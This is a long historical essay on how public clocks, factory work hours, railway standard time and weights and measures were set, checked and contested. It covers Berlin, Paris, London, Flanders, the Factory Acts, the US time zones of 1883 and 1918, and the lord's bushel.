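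In 1908 *The Times* published an editorial on London's "lying clocks", and readers joined in. John Cockburn of Upper Norwood wrote that clocks within a hundred yards of each other often differed by three or four minutes, and proposed "some censorship" of clocks on public view. The elector had heard almost the same complaint in 1679. The loudest critic, St John Wynne, had a commercial interest as a director of the Standard Time Company, which sold hourly electrical corrections. He gave a lecture mocking the Belville service as out of date, and the publicity brought Ruth Belville more customers.

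Gay's evidence suggests that the new standard of accuracy stayed inside observatories and a few workshops until very late in the nineteenth century. An observatory could settle what the correct time was but couldn't make shopkeepers' clocks show it, and London shopkeepers could decide the subscription wasn't worth the money.

### Does it matter if nobody can check?

Someone catching a train is better off with a clock that is five seconds wrong and impossible to check than with one that is ten minutes wrong and easy to check. A sundial can be read to within a minute or two at best, so once clocks kept time to the second, a sundial could reveal only their large errors.

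Large errors did happen, however. By the end of January 1880 Paris had six new precision clocks on its streets, connected to the Observatory by wires in the sewers. On 12 February *Le Figaro* reported that four of them were 3 seconds, 22 seconds, 27 seconds, and 5 minutes and 20 seconds behind Observatory time. A week later ice in the sewers cut the wires. Dikeç found complaints about the system for years afterwards. Traffic vibration was the main cause, and one clock had been put too close to the stove of a school canteen.

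These failures help to show which kind of check people needed. A person may want to know whether two clocks agree, whether a clock matches the observatory, or whether the observatory is right. Sauter is most concerned about the last, because checking that requires a telescope. But the faults that Parisians and Londoners complained about arose between the observatory and the street, in frozen wires, shaking gears and neglected shop clocks, and Cockburn could notice them without any astronomy.

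Regular radio signals later made it easy to compare a clock with the observatory. Davies notes in *Greenwich and Standard Time* that from 1924 the broadcast chimes of Big Ben and the six pips from Greenwich made even a poor clock adequate, because its owner could correct it often. Ordinary listeners could now detect errors in a public clock more precisely than Berliners with sundials ever had. But only specialists could judge whether Greenwich itself was right, and later atomic clocks did not change that.

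Public complaints also did some good before radio, prompting the Academy to write to Moellinger in 1801 and again in 1809. The Paris commission that chose the city's electrical system, by contrast, wanted clocks that would keep running if the connection broke, so that a malfunction would "go unnoticed". This made some sense, since a slightly wrong clock is more useful than a stopped one, but people can see that a stopped clock is broken and will trust one that has drifted five minutes.

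If the public can't check a source, someone can still catch its errors by comparing it with others. James Hamblet checked Western Union's clock against three observatories, so an error at one would have shown up against the other two. This works only if the sources are independent. The Post Office kept a second underground wire from Greenwich, on a different route, in case the first one failed. That protected Londoners against a broken wire, but a wrong signal from Greenwich would have reached them by either route.

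Published methods help even people who never use them, as long as competent people do use them and have a reason to check the results. Few Berliners can have worked out mean time from a calendar, but professors in other German towns could, and a mistake in the Academy's figures would have embarrassed it.

The public has less to check when someone else inspects the clocks. *‘Greenwich Observatory Time for the public benefit’* (Rooney and Nye, 2008) records that Kew Observatory began testing watches for the public in 1884, after lobbying by the British Horological Institute. In 1901 the Standard Time Company asked Greenwich to certify its own standard clock. Ruth Belville, who sold the time, got a certificate when she visited the Observatory, so her clients had a document from someone other than the seller. In Paris the Breguet company both installed the precision clocks and was responsible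 for monitoring them, and in 1887 the Observatory's director accused it of ignoring reports of faults. City engineers mostly blamed the traffic, but the director could compare the clocks with the Observatory's own, which a passer-by could not do.

A 1907 proposal called for fitting the Paris clocks with a signal to warn people when the connection had failed and the time could not be trusted. Passers-by could have understood it without a watch, a table or a clear sky.

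## Work by the clock: coordination and discipline

A slow street clock in Berlin or Paris could make people late for an appointment, but a wrong clock at work could cost them part of their wages or lengthen their day, so workers and employers had stronger reasons to argue about it.

Clocks serve two purposes at work, coordination and discipline. In coordination, a clock helps people who already want to do something together, and anyone who ignores it is immediately worse off, as in the game between the town and the railway. In discipline, one party uses the clock to hold another to account. A weaver who comes in late gains half an hour in bed, so an employer who objects has to notice the lateness and penalize it. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether people would keep to the time if nobody enforced it. Time discipline, which means ordering one's conduct by the clock, can come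 from compulsion like the employer's or from habit.

In the Flemish cloth town of Ypres, morning bells both coordinated hiring and disciplined journeymen weavers, who had finished their training and worked for wages. *Labour Time, Guild Time* (Stabel, 2014) describes the town's rules in the late fourteenth century. Journeymen who wanted work had to be standing at a set spot when the first bell rang, and masters had to finish hiring before the market closed. That bell helped both sides find each other. The men then hurried to their new masters' houses, where work began at the second bell. Ypres rules from around 1300 already let employers cut the wages of anyone who came late.

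### Work bells in the cloth towns

Medieval Flanders and neighbouring Artois probably had the densest concentration of industrial workers in Europe. In thirteenth-century Douai, the aldermen and at least two cloth inspectors decided when to ring the weavers' bell. Stabel finds no sign that weavers had a say. Merchants and landowners controlled such town governments, which could punish workers severely. Weaving by candlelight carried a fine of 100 shillings and banishment for life. A journeyman fuller, who trod cloth in a tub to thicken it, risked a £50 fine and a year's banishment if he walked out after a quarrel with his master.

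Many of the rules punished people for working too long. In 1343 Arras fined weavers 12 pence, about two days' pay for a skilled craftsman, for working outside the hours marked by the bells, and twice as much for working after vespers. The authorities wanted uniform hours so that no entrepreneur could get ahead of the others by running his looms longer, so the bell disciplined masters as well as journeymen. They relaxed the rules for customers, however. In Ghent the shearers, who finished the cloth, could work at night only if a merchant asked them to.

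Town authorities and employers set up the bells in nearly all of these cases, but workers did not always want shorter hours. In the early fourteenth century the journeymen fullers of Arras asked for longer days because the town fixed both their hours and their task, and they couldn't finish in the time allowed without straining their bodies. The aldermen refused. In the small town of Thérouanne, the bishop and cathedral chapter abolished the work bell in 1367 because it had caused so much discord among the workers.

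Most of this evidence consists of rules, which are a poor guide to what people did. The Ypres weavers' statutes of 1403 were strict with guild officers who failed to punish breaches of the hours, which suggests that some officers had been ignoring breaches.

### From the task to the hour

*Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), by the English historian E. P. Thompson, is the most influential account of how the clock came to govern work. Thompson begins with people who worked by the task, doing whatever needed doing until it was done. In 1782 Cornelius Ashworth, a weaver and small farmer near Halifax, could weave up to nine yards of cloth on a rainy day. One day the following January he wove two yards, walked to a nearby village, did odd jobs in the yard and wrote a letter. In many trades, men took Monday off, a custom known as "Saint Monday", and often Tuesday too, then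 made up for it later in the week. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, they did so by working fourteen or even sixteen hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday.

Thompson argues that work changes when one person buys another's time. An employer who has paid for a day wants all of it, and the worker starts to distinguish the employer's time from his own. Time, he writes, "is not passed but spent". This could happen without clocks. Seventeenth-century farmers measured fields in "dayworks", the amount a man could mow in a day. But that amount depended on how thick the corn was and whether the weather had flattened it, so it was simpler to count hours.

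Employers then had to get people to keep those hours, and schools and preachers helped. In 1755 the Manchester clergyman John Clayton praised charity schools for making children get up early and observe hours punctually. William Temple proposed in 1770 sending poor children to workhouses at the age of four and keeping them busy for twelve hours a day, "whether they earn their living or not", so that they would learn to like constant employment. The Methodist Sunday schools in York fined teachers who came late. In a tract by the evangelical writer Hannah More, a farmer paying his labourers on Saturday night thinks of the Day of Judgement, because a man who idled at a fair that week can no longer make up the lost work.

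These sources show what reformers wanted, but it is much harder to know what they achieved. Thompson concedes that Clayton seems to have converted few of the local weavers and that nobody can quantify a population's sense of time. His better evidence is that workers changed their demands. The first generation of factory workers learned from their masters that time mattered, the second formed committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. By then workers had accepted their employers' idea that time is money, and were fighting over hours and pay instead of resisting time discipline itself.

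The sequence oversimplifies the history of workers outside the factories. London tailors were bargaining over hours half a century before the first cotton mills. They won shorter hours in 1721 and again in 1768, though each time they lost part of their meal and drinking breaks.

### Who held the clock

Around 1700 the owner of the Crowley ironworks issued a rule book of more than 100,000 words. The working day ran from five in the morning to eight at night, which left thirteen and a half hours of "neat service" after an hour and a half for meals. A monitor recorded each day worker's comings and goings to the minute and deducted time spent drinking, smoking, singing, reading the news or quarrelling.

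Crowley had found that some clerks were timing work by a slow clock when workers arrived and a fast one when they left. He named two "black traitors" who had allowed it. He ordered that nobody should use any clock, bell, watch or dial except the monitor's, which only the clock-keeper could alter. He also had the warden of the mill keep his watch locked up.

Early textile workers accused their masters of the same trick in reverse. A Dundee man recalled that factories often put their clocks forward in the morning and back at night. If a mill's day ran from six to eight, a clock that was ten minutes fast in the morning and ten minutes slow in the evening would make workers start at 5:50 and stop at 8:10. The owner would gain twenty minutes of work a day, or two hours in a six-day week. A clock that was ten minutes fast all day would not have lengthened the day, because work would also have ended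 ten minutes early. A worker could therefore detect the trick with any watch that ran steadily, even one set to the wrong time.

That helps to explain why some masters objected to watches. A witness who had worked at a Mr Braid's mill said that only the master, his son and one worker had a watch. After the worker told the others the time, his watch was "taken from him and given into the master's custody". According to the same recollection, workmen in Dundee were afraid to carry a watch because masters often dismissed people who knew too much about clocks.

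These stories come from the workers' side. Thompson took the one about Braid's mill from an 1857 history of the factory reform movement, and the Dundee memoir came out in 1887, long after the events. Another witness told a parliamentary committee in 1831–32 about a clock whose minute hand dropped three minutes at once, which cut a half-hour break to 27 minutes. These accounts don't establish how common the practice was, and Thompson blames only "some of the worst masters". But Crowley, who had the opposite interest, described clerks doing much the same thing. It seems plausible that people on both sides tampered with the time when money depended on it.

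Watches were also expensive. Thompson thinks few labourers could have afforded one in the mid-eighteenth century. By the 1830s a working metal watch cost about £1. In parts of Sussex, twenty people would form a club, each pay in five shillings a week for twenty weeks, and draw lots each week for a £5 timepiece. Thompson treats these purchases mostly as a matter of convenience, savings and prestige. Owning a watch must also have made it easier for workers to check a master's clock.

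### Did factories create time discipline?

The bells of Douai, which rang more than five hundred years before the first cotton mills, are strong evidence that factories did not invent time discipline. Sauter's study of Berlin is further evidence. Thompson doesn't quite claim that factories invented it. He writes that people timed work before clocks were common, and his own example of a fully disciplined workplace, the Crowley works, is about seventy years older than the mills.

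According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Dohrn-van Rossum found in his history of the hour that the day remained the basic unit of work until the eighteenth century. Employers seldom calculated pay by the hour, except for overtime or when someone failed to turn up. This fits the view that selling one's labour by the hour came late. But he also found that clocks changed work well before factories, because fixed hours helped workers, employers and rival crafts to reach compromises and, as with sermons, to enforce them. The Church's hours were too vague for this, since a limit on the working day protects a journeyman only if he and his master can agree on when it has ended.

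The geographers Glennie and Thrift (1996), in *Reworking E.P. Thompson's 'Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism'*, object to treating time discipline as a single thing. They separate standardisation (people doing the same things at the same times), regularity (people repeating a routine) and coordination (people fitting their activities together). This distinction helps explain the potteries, where children made the handles before the potter needed them, so the work was coordinated even though nobody's week was regular. Birth (2022), in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time*, argues that Thompson also misunderstood how people thought about time before industrialisation.

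The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimated how much people worked from testimony at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when a crime took place. A man who was at his bench at four o'clock on a Monday provides one observation, and many such observations can be treated like a modern time-use survey. Voth concluded that Londoners worked a much longer year in 1800 than in the middle of the eighteenth century, mainly because they had given up Saint Monday and many religious holidays, while their working day had hardly changed. The effect could be large, since going from five days a week to six adds a fifth to the hours worked.

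London had few large factories, so if Voth is right, people there started to work more without a factory clock to make them. His method can't show why, but they may have needed the money or wanted to buy more things. But a witness in a London trial in 1811 complained that workers, saddlers in particular, still kept Saint Monday "religiously" and generally followed it with a Saint Tuesday. One witness is weaker evidence than a large sample, but the complaint suggests that the custom survived in some trades.

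The part of Thompson's argument that seems to survive is about control. Aldermen set the bell in Douai, and although many of them were merchants, they had to balance the interests of competing employers. A mill master owned the clock and gained from every minute it added to the working day.

### The public clock in the Factory Act of 1844

The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* dealt with this problem by taking control of important evidence away from employers. Inspectors could enter a factory at any hour when anyone was working there, and could question workers alone. A surgeon who ran a factory or had a financial interest in one could not be an official certifier of children's ages. If a doctor who was not an official certifier signed the certificate, a magistrate had to countersign it, and that magistrate could not be a factory occupier or the father, son or brother of one.

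The 1844 Factory Act limited children between eight and thirteen to six and a half hours a day. Women and "young persons" under eighteen could work no more than twelve hours on weekdays and nine on Saturdays, according to the factory inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act*. The Act set no limit for men, but in practice they mostly stopped when the others did, because they couldn't run the machines without their help.

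In *Capital Volume One*, Marx quotes the factory-law clause on clocks: "The time shall be regulated by a public clock". His own example is the nearest railway clock, by which the factory would set its clock. Later British factory law let the inspector name the clock in writing, either a public clock or any other open to public view. UK Parliament's *1878 Factory Workshop Act* still had a section headed "Regulation of hours by public clock".

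Like Crowley's order, the clause picks out one clock and makes the others irrelevant. But Crowley kept his timepiece where the workers couldn't touch it, while Parliament chose one that anyone could read and the employer couldn't touch. A railway company was also a private business, but it gained nothing by lengthening a cotton spinner's day. Clocks could therefore serve employers or workers, depending on whose clock counted as evidence.

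A public clock couldn't settle every dispute, because it shows when a mill starts and stops but not how long one woman has worked if she comes and goes during the day. Some mill-owners used relays, staggering workers' hours so that the machines ran longer than any one person was allowed to work. The 1844 Act was meant to stop this by counting everyone's hours from the moment the first child or young person started in the morning. If one started at eight and another at ten, both had to finish at the same time.

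The relays came back after the Ten Hours Act took full effect in May 1848. Owners broke ten hours of work into short stretches spread over a fifteen-hour day, and the inspector Leonard Horner reported that he could not tell whether anyone in such a mill was working too long. He brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in only one. In Stockport, an inspector rejected the relay scheme of a cotton spinner called Eskrigge. Eskrigge later sat as a magistrate at the trial of another spinner for using the same scheme. Three of the four magistrates were cotton spinners, and the bench acquitted the defendant. Eskrigge then introduced the system in his own mill. This account comes from Marx, who was an enemy of the mill-owners but relied heavily on the inspectors' official reports.

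In February 1850 one of the highest courts in England ruled that the relays went against the intention of the 1844 Act but not its wording. After angry workers' meetings in Lancashire and Yorkshire, Parliament passed a compromise that August. Women and young persons would now work ten and a half hours on weekdays instead of the ten promised under the 1847 Act, but only between six in the morning and six in the evening, and everyone had to take meals at the same time. In return, an inspector who found a woman at a machine at half past six in the evening needed only a public clock to prove the offence.

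## Railway time: private rules that became law

Marx gave the nearest railway clock as an example of a public clock for factories. In the 1840s railway clocks often showed a different time from the town hall clock, because railway companies had begun to keep one city's time at every station on a line. Britain made the railways' time its legal time in 1880, and the United States wrote a version of the railways' time zones into law in 1918.

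In private rule-making, people outside government write a rule that others end up following. Ratification is the later adoption in law of a rule that private bodies or custom had already put into use. Railway time went through both, roughly in this order:

1. A company needs one time along its line, so that its trains and its timetable agree.
2. It picks the time of one city, usually the largest it serves or the one where it has its head office.
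3. Companies whose lines meet agree on a shared time.
4. Towns along the lines decide whether to set their own clocks by it.
5. Where the two times differ, courts decide what "noon" or "ten o'clock" means in a contract or a statute.
6. A legislature writes the railways' time into law, sometimes with changes.

### One time along the line

In 1834 the South Carolina Canal and Rail Road Company ran the longest railway in the world, 136 miles from Charleston to Hamburg, but could not get its passenger trains to keep regular times. According to Bartky, its chief engineer blamed the lack of a uniform time at the stations and put well-regulated clocks at six of them.

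On single track, safety also depended on shared time. The timetable told a conductor where to pull onto a siding and wait for the train coming the other way. A train going 30 miles an hour covers half a mile a minute, so a conductor whose watch is five minutes wrong can misjudge another train's position by two and a half miles. ABA Journal's *Nov. 18, 1883* describes a head-on collision on the Providence & Worcester Railroad that killed 14 people in August 1853. The conductor of one train thought he had time to reach the siding, but he was using a watch borrowed from a milkman, and nobody had set it to company time.

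The collision is a good argument for using one time on each line, but weak evidence that the whole country needed a single time. The company already had a standard, and the conductor's watch didn't match it. Bartky makes a similar point about railway safety generally. By the 1850s, superintendents were plotting trains on charts that needed one consistent time, but any time would do. From about 1855, dispatchers also controlled trains by telegraph, which kept the trains apart whatever time the timetable used.

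The timetable therefore bound employees and passengers in different ways. Employees were under orders to follow it, and a company could punish a conductor who kept the wrong time. The company could only announce the timetable to passengers, who had to follow it or miss the train.

Some railway companies used the time of two cities, or of none. Akkermans, a curator at Royal Museums Greenwich, notes that the North Western Railway ran its trains on Liverpool time towards London and on London time coming back. In 1849 the railways of New England agreed to use a time that no town had kept before, that of a meridian two minutes west of Boston. They probably chose it because it divided their region in half.

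### Britain: force of example

The Great Western Railway adopted London (Greenwich) time in November 1840, according to Network Rail's *180 years of railway time*. Science Museum Group's *'Railway Time' clock* dates the change a year later. The company warned passengers in its timetable that London time was 11 minutes ahead of Bristol time. Someone who reached Bristol station at ten by the town's clocks would have missed the ten o'clock train by 11 minutes.

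In 1845 Henry Booth of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway petitioned Parliament for a uniform time, so that clocks across the country would match London's. Parliament passed no such law, and the railway companies went ahead without one. Several of them had set up the Railway Clearing House in 1842 to divide the revenue from journeys over more than one company's line. In September 1847 it recommended that every station adopt Greenwich time as soon as the Post Office allowed. The Post Office was a government department that sent its mail by train, so the decision was not entirely private. Two large companies switched to Greenwich time on 1 December, and Liverpool's mayor and council had the main public clocks changed the same day.

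Other places tried to keep both times. In 1846 Nottingham's council ordered a third hand for the town clocks, to show London time. The royal clockmaker Benjamin Vulliamy proposed that clocks across the country have a gilt minute hand for London time and a steel one for local time. Most of the civil engineers who discussed his idea thought it would be easier to show only Greenwich time. In Exeter, which was 14 minutes behind London, the cathedral clock was the city's main timekeeper, and the cathedral's dean resisted railway time until November 1852.

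The Science Museum Group says the towns adopted Greenwich time through "force of example", and reports an estimate that 98 per cent of public clocks in Great Britain and Ireland showed it by 1855. The figure probably leaves out Ireland, where Dublin time was still the norm in 1880. Rooney and Nye, however, write that standard time took more than fifty years to become widespread in Britain. Both claims can be true if the estimate covers only clocks on public buildings. A town hall could change its clock in an afternoon, but that did not change the shop and household clocks that people also relied on.

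Britain's geography made this easier. England and Scotland together span 37 minutes of solar time, so nobody had to accept a noon far from the sun's.

### Ten o'clock in Dorchester

Until 1880 no British statute defined the time of day. Dorchester Civic Society's *Dorchester time* describes a case where this mattered at the Dorchester assizes, the periodic sittings of the higher courts. The judge took his seat at ten by the courtroom clock, which kept Greenwich time. Nobody had come for the defendant, so the judge directed a verdict for the plaintiff. The defendant's lawyer then walked in and asked for the case to be heard again, because by the town clock it was still a minute and a half before ten.

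Dorchester is nearly two and a half degrees west of Greenwich, so its time was almost ten minutes behind London's, and the lawyer was about eight minutes late by the courtroom clock. The Civic Society's figure of a minute and a half is too small, because the lawyer would then have arrived just as the judge sat down, before the judge could have called the case and directed a verdict.

In *Curtis v March* (1858), the Court of Exchequer in London granted the defendant a new trial. "Ten o'clock is ten o'clock according to the time of the place," the judges held, and neither a town council nor a railway company could alter it. They also reasoned that anyone who heard that the court would sit at ten would naturally assume this meant local time, unless told otherwise.

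These two grounds can lead to different results. If the meaning of "ten o'clock" depends on what listeners naturally understand, it changes once they live by Greenwich time, as people in most towns already did. But if no council or company can alter the time of a place, the meaning stays the same whatever people understand. A lawyer in Liverpool could therefore have argued for either Greenwich or local time.

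The uncertainty could affect birth dates as well as court hours. An article in Charles Dickens's weekly *All the Year Round*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, tells of a woman whose relations never knew which day she was born, because the doctor's watch showed a little before midnight but the church clock had just struck twelve. No inheritance depended on the date in her case, but one could have.

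Parliament settled the question in August 1880, within seven weeks of the bill's introduction. The single operative section of the UK Parliament's *Statutes (Definition of Time) Act, 1880* defined any expression of time in an Act, deed or other legal instrument as Greenwich mean time in Great Britain and Dublin mean time in Ireland, "unless it is otherwise specifically stated". The Act governed how courts read documents and did not require anyone to change a clock. Parties to a contract could still specify local time, such as Dorchester time.

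### How many times did Americans keep?

Histories of American timekeeping disagree about how many times were in use before 1883, partly because they count different things. One count is of railway times, which companies used to run their trains. Cleveland Abbe, the weather forecaster who wanted towns to give up local time, listed 75 of these in 1879. Chicago magazine quotes *Chicago Tribune* reports of nearly 80 in 1882 and 53 in 1883. The ABA Journal gives 56 for 1883, and Bartky gives 49. The figure of nearly 80 may repeat Abbe's list, since a third of the railway times are unlikely to have disappeared in one year. Bartky's figures show that the variety was mostly among the smaller lines. Of 316 railways, 208 used the times of eight cities, and the other 108 used the remaining 41 times.

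Milliken, in *Whose Time is it Anyway?*, counts more than 144 local times in North America, while the *Tribune* put the number set by American cities at about a hundred. Every longitude has its own local time. The United States spans nearly four hours, so rounding to the nearest minute gives fewer than 240 possible local times, and any smaller total depends on which towns are counted. American Heritage reports 38 in Wisconsin. The state spans only about 24 minutes, so some of those times must have differed by less than a minute.

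For a traveller, the 49 railway times mattered more than the hundred or more local ones. They touched or overlapped at about 300 places.

### Dowd's plan and Abbe's aurora

To help travellers, Charles Dowd, the head of a women's seminary in Saratoga Springs, New York, first thought of putting every railway on Washington time. But when he calculated the difference between local time and Washington time for about 8,000 places along 500 lines, some differences were almost four hours, and railway managers told him that more than an hour was impractical. He therefore divided the country into zones an hour apart. The zones were only for railways, and each town would have kept its local time.

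In 1873 the managers replied that the disadvantages were not serious enough to require immediate action. Bartky thinks they were right about their own business. He found two items on uniform time in the industry's journals between 1852 and 1860, none in the following decade and seven between 1870 and 1881. American Heritage, however, describes the railways as the business that suffered most from multiple times. The scarcity of journal items supports Bartky, although managers may have dealt with the problem in private meetings, where neighbouring companies arranged their connections.

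The pressure for change came from scientists. On 7 April 1874 people from Maine to the Dakota territory saw an aurora, and Abbe collected reports from twenty government weather offices and eighty volunteers to work out its height and compare the aurora with weather and magnetic readings taken at the same moment. But the volunteers' instructions assumed that town clocks showed local time, and many now showed a railway's time, so Abbe often could not tell which time an observer had used. He took the problem to the American Metrological Society, whose 1879 report recommended at most five times for North America, an hour apart, as a step towards a single time.

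Governments then got involved. Connecticut passed its 1881 law on New York time at the urging of a Yale astronomer who wanted more revenue from his observatory's time service. In December of that year the Naval Observatory had a bill introduced in Congress to make Washington time the national standard and require railways to print it in their timetables. The bill died in the House the following July. By early 1883 Connecticut's railroad commissioners were threatening compulsory legislation against companies that ignored the state's time.

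### Allen and the vote of October 1883

William Allen was secretary of the General Time Convention, a group of managers from the main eastern lines who met to coordinate through trains. He also edited the industry's monthly timetable guide and had joined the Metrological Society, so he knew what the scientists were doing. In April 1883 he urged the railways to "settle this question among ourselves" rather than leave it to the "infinite wisdom" of state legislatures.

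Milliken writes that the railway companies feared government intervention would cut into their profits. Bartky's evidence suggests that this fear was mainly Allen's. A time standard had little effect on revenue, and another trade journal, *The Railway Age*, had welcomed the scientists' campaign for legislation.

Allen based his zones on the times railways already used. He sorted ten of the most widely used times into an eastern group and a midwestern one, then took the meridian halfway between the easternmost and westernmost points of each group's lines. The two meridians were almost exactly an hour apart, and the eastern one fell within six seconds of the 75th meridian west of Greenwich. When Atlanta replaced Detroit a few weeks later as the westernmost city in the eastern group, the midpoint should have moved, but Allen kept the same meridian. No American city based its time on it, which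 kept New York, Philadelphia and Washington from quarrelling over whose time to adopt.

Trains would change time where they already did, at the end of a line or of an operating division. This cut the number of places where one time met another from about 300 to about 40, but it also made the zones irregular. Allen promised that standard and local time would differ by about thirty minutes at most, but the difference reached 66 minutes in the central zone.

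He sent a circular to 570 railways and reported in October that companies with 79,041 miles of track were in favour. Of the convention's own members, 33 companies had voted for the plan and two against, with two abstaining. On the morning of 18 November, the Louisville & Nashville Railroad had every train and engine stop at ten o'clock, wherever it was, and stand for eighteen minutes. The railroad then set all clocks and watches back to ten.

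The railway companies could not change city clocks, and they needed the agreement of some cities more than others. The north-eastern railways would accept the new time only if Boston did, and Harvard's astronomers helped persuade the city government. The Illinois Central waited for Chicago, where some workers feared that a change of about nine minutes would lengthen their hours. The city gave way in December. New York's mayor ordered the change, while Bangor's vetoed it. By April 1884, 78 of the 100 main American cities had adopted the new time.

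In Washington, the attorney general thought that any change of time required an act of Congress. Bartky dates that act to March 1884, although according to American Heritage, government clocks there kept the old time for some years. Connecticut amended its statute to match the railways' zones, two years after trying to make the railways use the time it had chosen.

The *Indianapolis Sentinel* printed the best-known protest, complaining that people would have to marry and die by railroad time and predicting that the sun, moon and stars would have to give in. Milliken calls it a scathing condemnation. Bartky reads it as tongue-in-cheek and notes that the paper had joked about the change two days earlier. The line about the stars suggests a joke, but the joke depended on readers noticing that a railway convention had in fact "taken charge of the time business".

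### What noon meant in court

With no national statute, American judges had to decide which time applied. *Litigating Time in America at the Turn of the Twentieth Century* (Parrish, 2003) finds at least sixteen such cases between 1870 and 1920.

The Massachusetts man who was late only by the old time won on appeal because Judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a US Supreme Court justice, let him rely on the new standard. His opponent had argued that it was invalid because the legislature had not approved it. Georgia's highest court took the opponent's view in 1889, in a case where a jury had returned its verdict on Sunday by local time but Saturday by the slower railway time. The judges refused to let an artificial standard "fixed by persons in a certain line of business" replace the one the law recognised.

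The Iowa Supreme Court decided *Jones v. German Ins. Co. of Freeport, Ill.* ten years later. A fire policy on property in Creston, Iowa, ran until noon on 18 September 1897, and a fire broke out that day at about 11:45 local time. Creston is more than four degrees west of the 90th meridian, so standard time there was 17½ minutes ahead of local time, and by the railway's clock the policy had expired two and a half minutes before the fire. The insurer refused to pay, but the court ruled against it. The judges accepted that one time for the whole state might be wise, but without a statute they would not let "nature's timepiece" give way to the convenience of railway companies. They reasoned that if businesses could change the time, they could just as well put the entire country on one time and turn part of Saturday into Sunday.

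The court applied local mean time, which it correctly described as the time of an imaginary sun that moves at a steady speed. It called the difference between mean and true solar time "slight", though in early November the gap reaches about sixteen minutes, nearly as much as the 17½-minute correction for standard time that the court refused to accept. The difference was that mean time had generations of law and usage behind it, while standard time had only a vote of railway companies.

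The decisions in Dorchester, Massachusetts and Iowa differ on which time was right, but each saved someone from losing a case or a claim by a few minutes. Judges may have cared as much about preventing that as about which time was correct. But a court ruled against a bartender who served after the legal closing time of eleven and argued that he had six minutes left by solar time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Standardization of Time Arrived in America*.

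### The Acts of 1918 and 1966

Congress was indifferent to an 1889 bill to make standard time official. It acted in March 1918, mainly because it wanted to advance the clocks in summer to save fuel during the war, which required a common time. The Act, as reprinted by America's Best History, divided the continental United States into five zones. Four used the railways' meridians, the 75th, 90th, 105th and 120th. The fifth covered only Alaska, whereas the fifth in Allen's plan had covered eastern Canada.

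The Newberry Library's statement that the Act made official what was already true in practice is right about the meridians but not the boundaries. Congress left the boundaries to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railways. The commission stopped dividing cities between zones and kept much closer to the theory of hour-wide bands than Allen had. The railways had drawn the first zones, but where their trains crossed a boundary at an awkward place, they now needed an "operating exception" to carry one zone's time into the next as far as a convenient terminus.

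Towns and counties still had some choice over daylight saving time, and for most of the years from 1920 to 1967 many railways showed standard time in cities that had put their clocks forward. The Uniform Time Act of 1966 ended this local choice in 1967, 84 years after the railways' vote.

### Who decided in 1883

In *Keeping Watch* (1990), the historian Michael O'Malley presents standard time as a transfer of authority over clocks from the sun and particular places to railways and commerce. Bartky gives a milder account, in which scientists had been working towards uniform time for years, the railways offered a practical version, and cities were free to adopt it or not.

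A good deal of evidence favours Bartky. Railways waited for Boston and Chicago to agree, 22 of the hundred main cities had not changed after five months, and the companies did not punish towns that refused. The cities that refused were mostly near the edges of zones, where standard time differed most from solar time. One would expect this pattern if towns were weighing the advantages and disadvantages rather than simply giving in.

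However, Bartky's own research weakens the idea that railways and scientists were solving a shared problem. The scientists had a problem, but the railway managers said in 1873 that they didn't, and they changed their minds when legislatures threatened to decide for them. Allen wanted to keep the decision within the industry, and he succeeded for 35 years. The railways seem to have taken over the power to write the rule, although towns could still refuse to adopt it. Towns had no part in drawing the zones, and Allen measured support in miles of track, which a city on the edge of a zone didn't have.

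The railways showed that private companies could change the time of a continent without a national statute, since federal law came 35 years after their vote. Hundreds of railways switched in an orderly way, nobody reported a train accident on the day of the change, and by the end of 1884 only two short lines near Pittsburgh were outside the system.

The railroads did not prove that law was unnecessary, because much of the adoption was public, through city ordinances and the statutes of about fifteen states. Where there was no statute, a fire insurance claim could depend on the 17½-minute difference between solar and standard time. An astronomer wrote in 1904 that people in some cities still had to allow twenty minutes' margin for appointments. Government also influenced the industry's own action, since the threat of legislation prompted Allen to act.

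The case is also a poor guide to rules that cost companies money. Setting back a clock costs almost nothing, and each railway gained from doing it when the others did. Bartky compares it with other standards from the same period. The railways agreed on uniform train signals among themselves, but it took a federal law of 1893 to complete the change to air brakes and automatic couplers. The companies had to pay to fit these to every car, and much of the benefit went to the brakemen who had been losing fingers and hands between the cars.

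## Weights, measures and world time: from local custom to state and treaty

The American railways needed one time so that a timetable printed in one city meant the same thing in another. Rulers had wanted similar uniformity in weights and measures for centuries. In 1215 Magna Carta promised a single measure of corn, the London quarter, for the whole of England. Uniform units, which have the same value everywhere in a territory, help rulers govern because an official who writes "one bushel" in a tax order knows how much grain to expect. They can also help the person who pays, since a lord or tax collector can no longer quietly change the size of a bushel.

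### The lord's bushel

In *Measures and Men* (1970), the standard work on older measures, the Polish economic historian Witold Kula argued that people used these measures to record what mattered to them, so they were not clumsy early attempts at precision. Farmers often measured a field by the seed it took or the days needed to plough it, which were better guides to its worth than its area. In many towns, when grain was expensive, bakers kept the price of a loaf the same and made it smaller.

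A bushel was a physical vessel. Anyone handing over grain in it had to know whether to level the top with a stick or leave it heaped, and whether to pour from the knee or the shoulder, since grain poured from higher up packs tighter. A wide, shallow bushel also carries a bigger heap than a narrow one. Kula treats the heaping, the pouring height and the vessel's shape as terms of the bargain between lord and peasant.

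Suppose a family harvests 3,000 litres of wheat a year and owes its lord 20 bushels. The lord's bushel holds 30 litres when level, and heaped wheat forms a cone that slopes at about 27 degrees.

| Bushel used | Grain in one bushel | Rent of 20 bushels | Share of harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 litres, level | 30.0 litres | 600 litres | 20% |
| 30 litres, 36 cm across, heaped | 33.1 litres | 662 litres | 22% |
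| 30 litres, 48 cm across, heaped | 37.4 litres | 748 litres | 25% |
| 40 litres, level | 40.0 litres | 800 litres | 27% |

The rent is 20 bushels in every row, but the family hands over a third more grain in the last row than in the first. The extra 200 litres would have been most of a year's bread for one person. A lord can use the same trick with loans, lending level bushels and collecting wide, heaped ones, to earn about 25 per cent without charging any stated interest.

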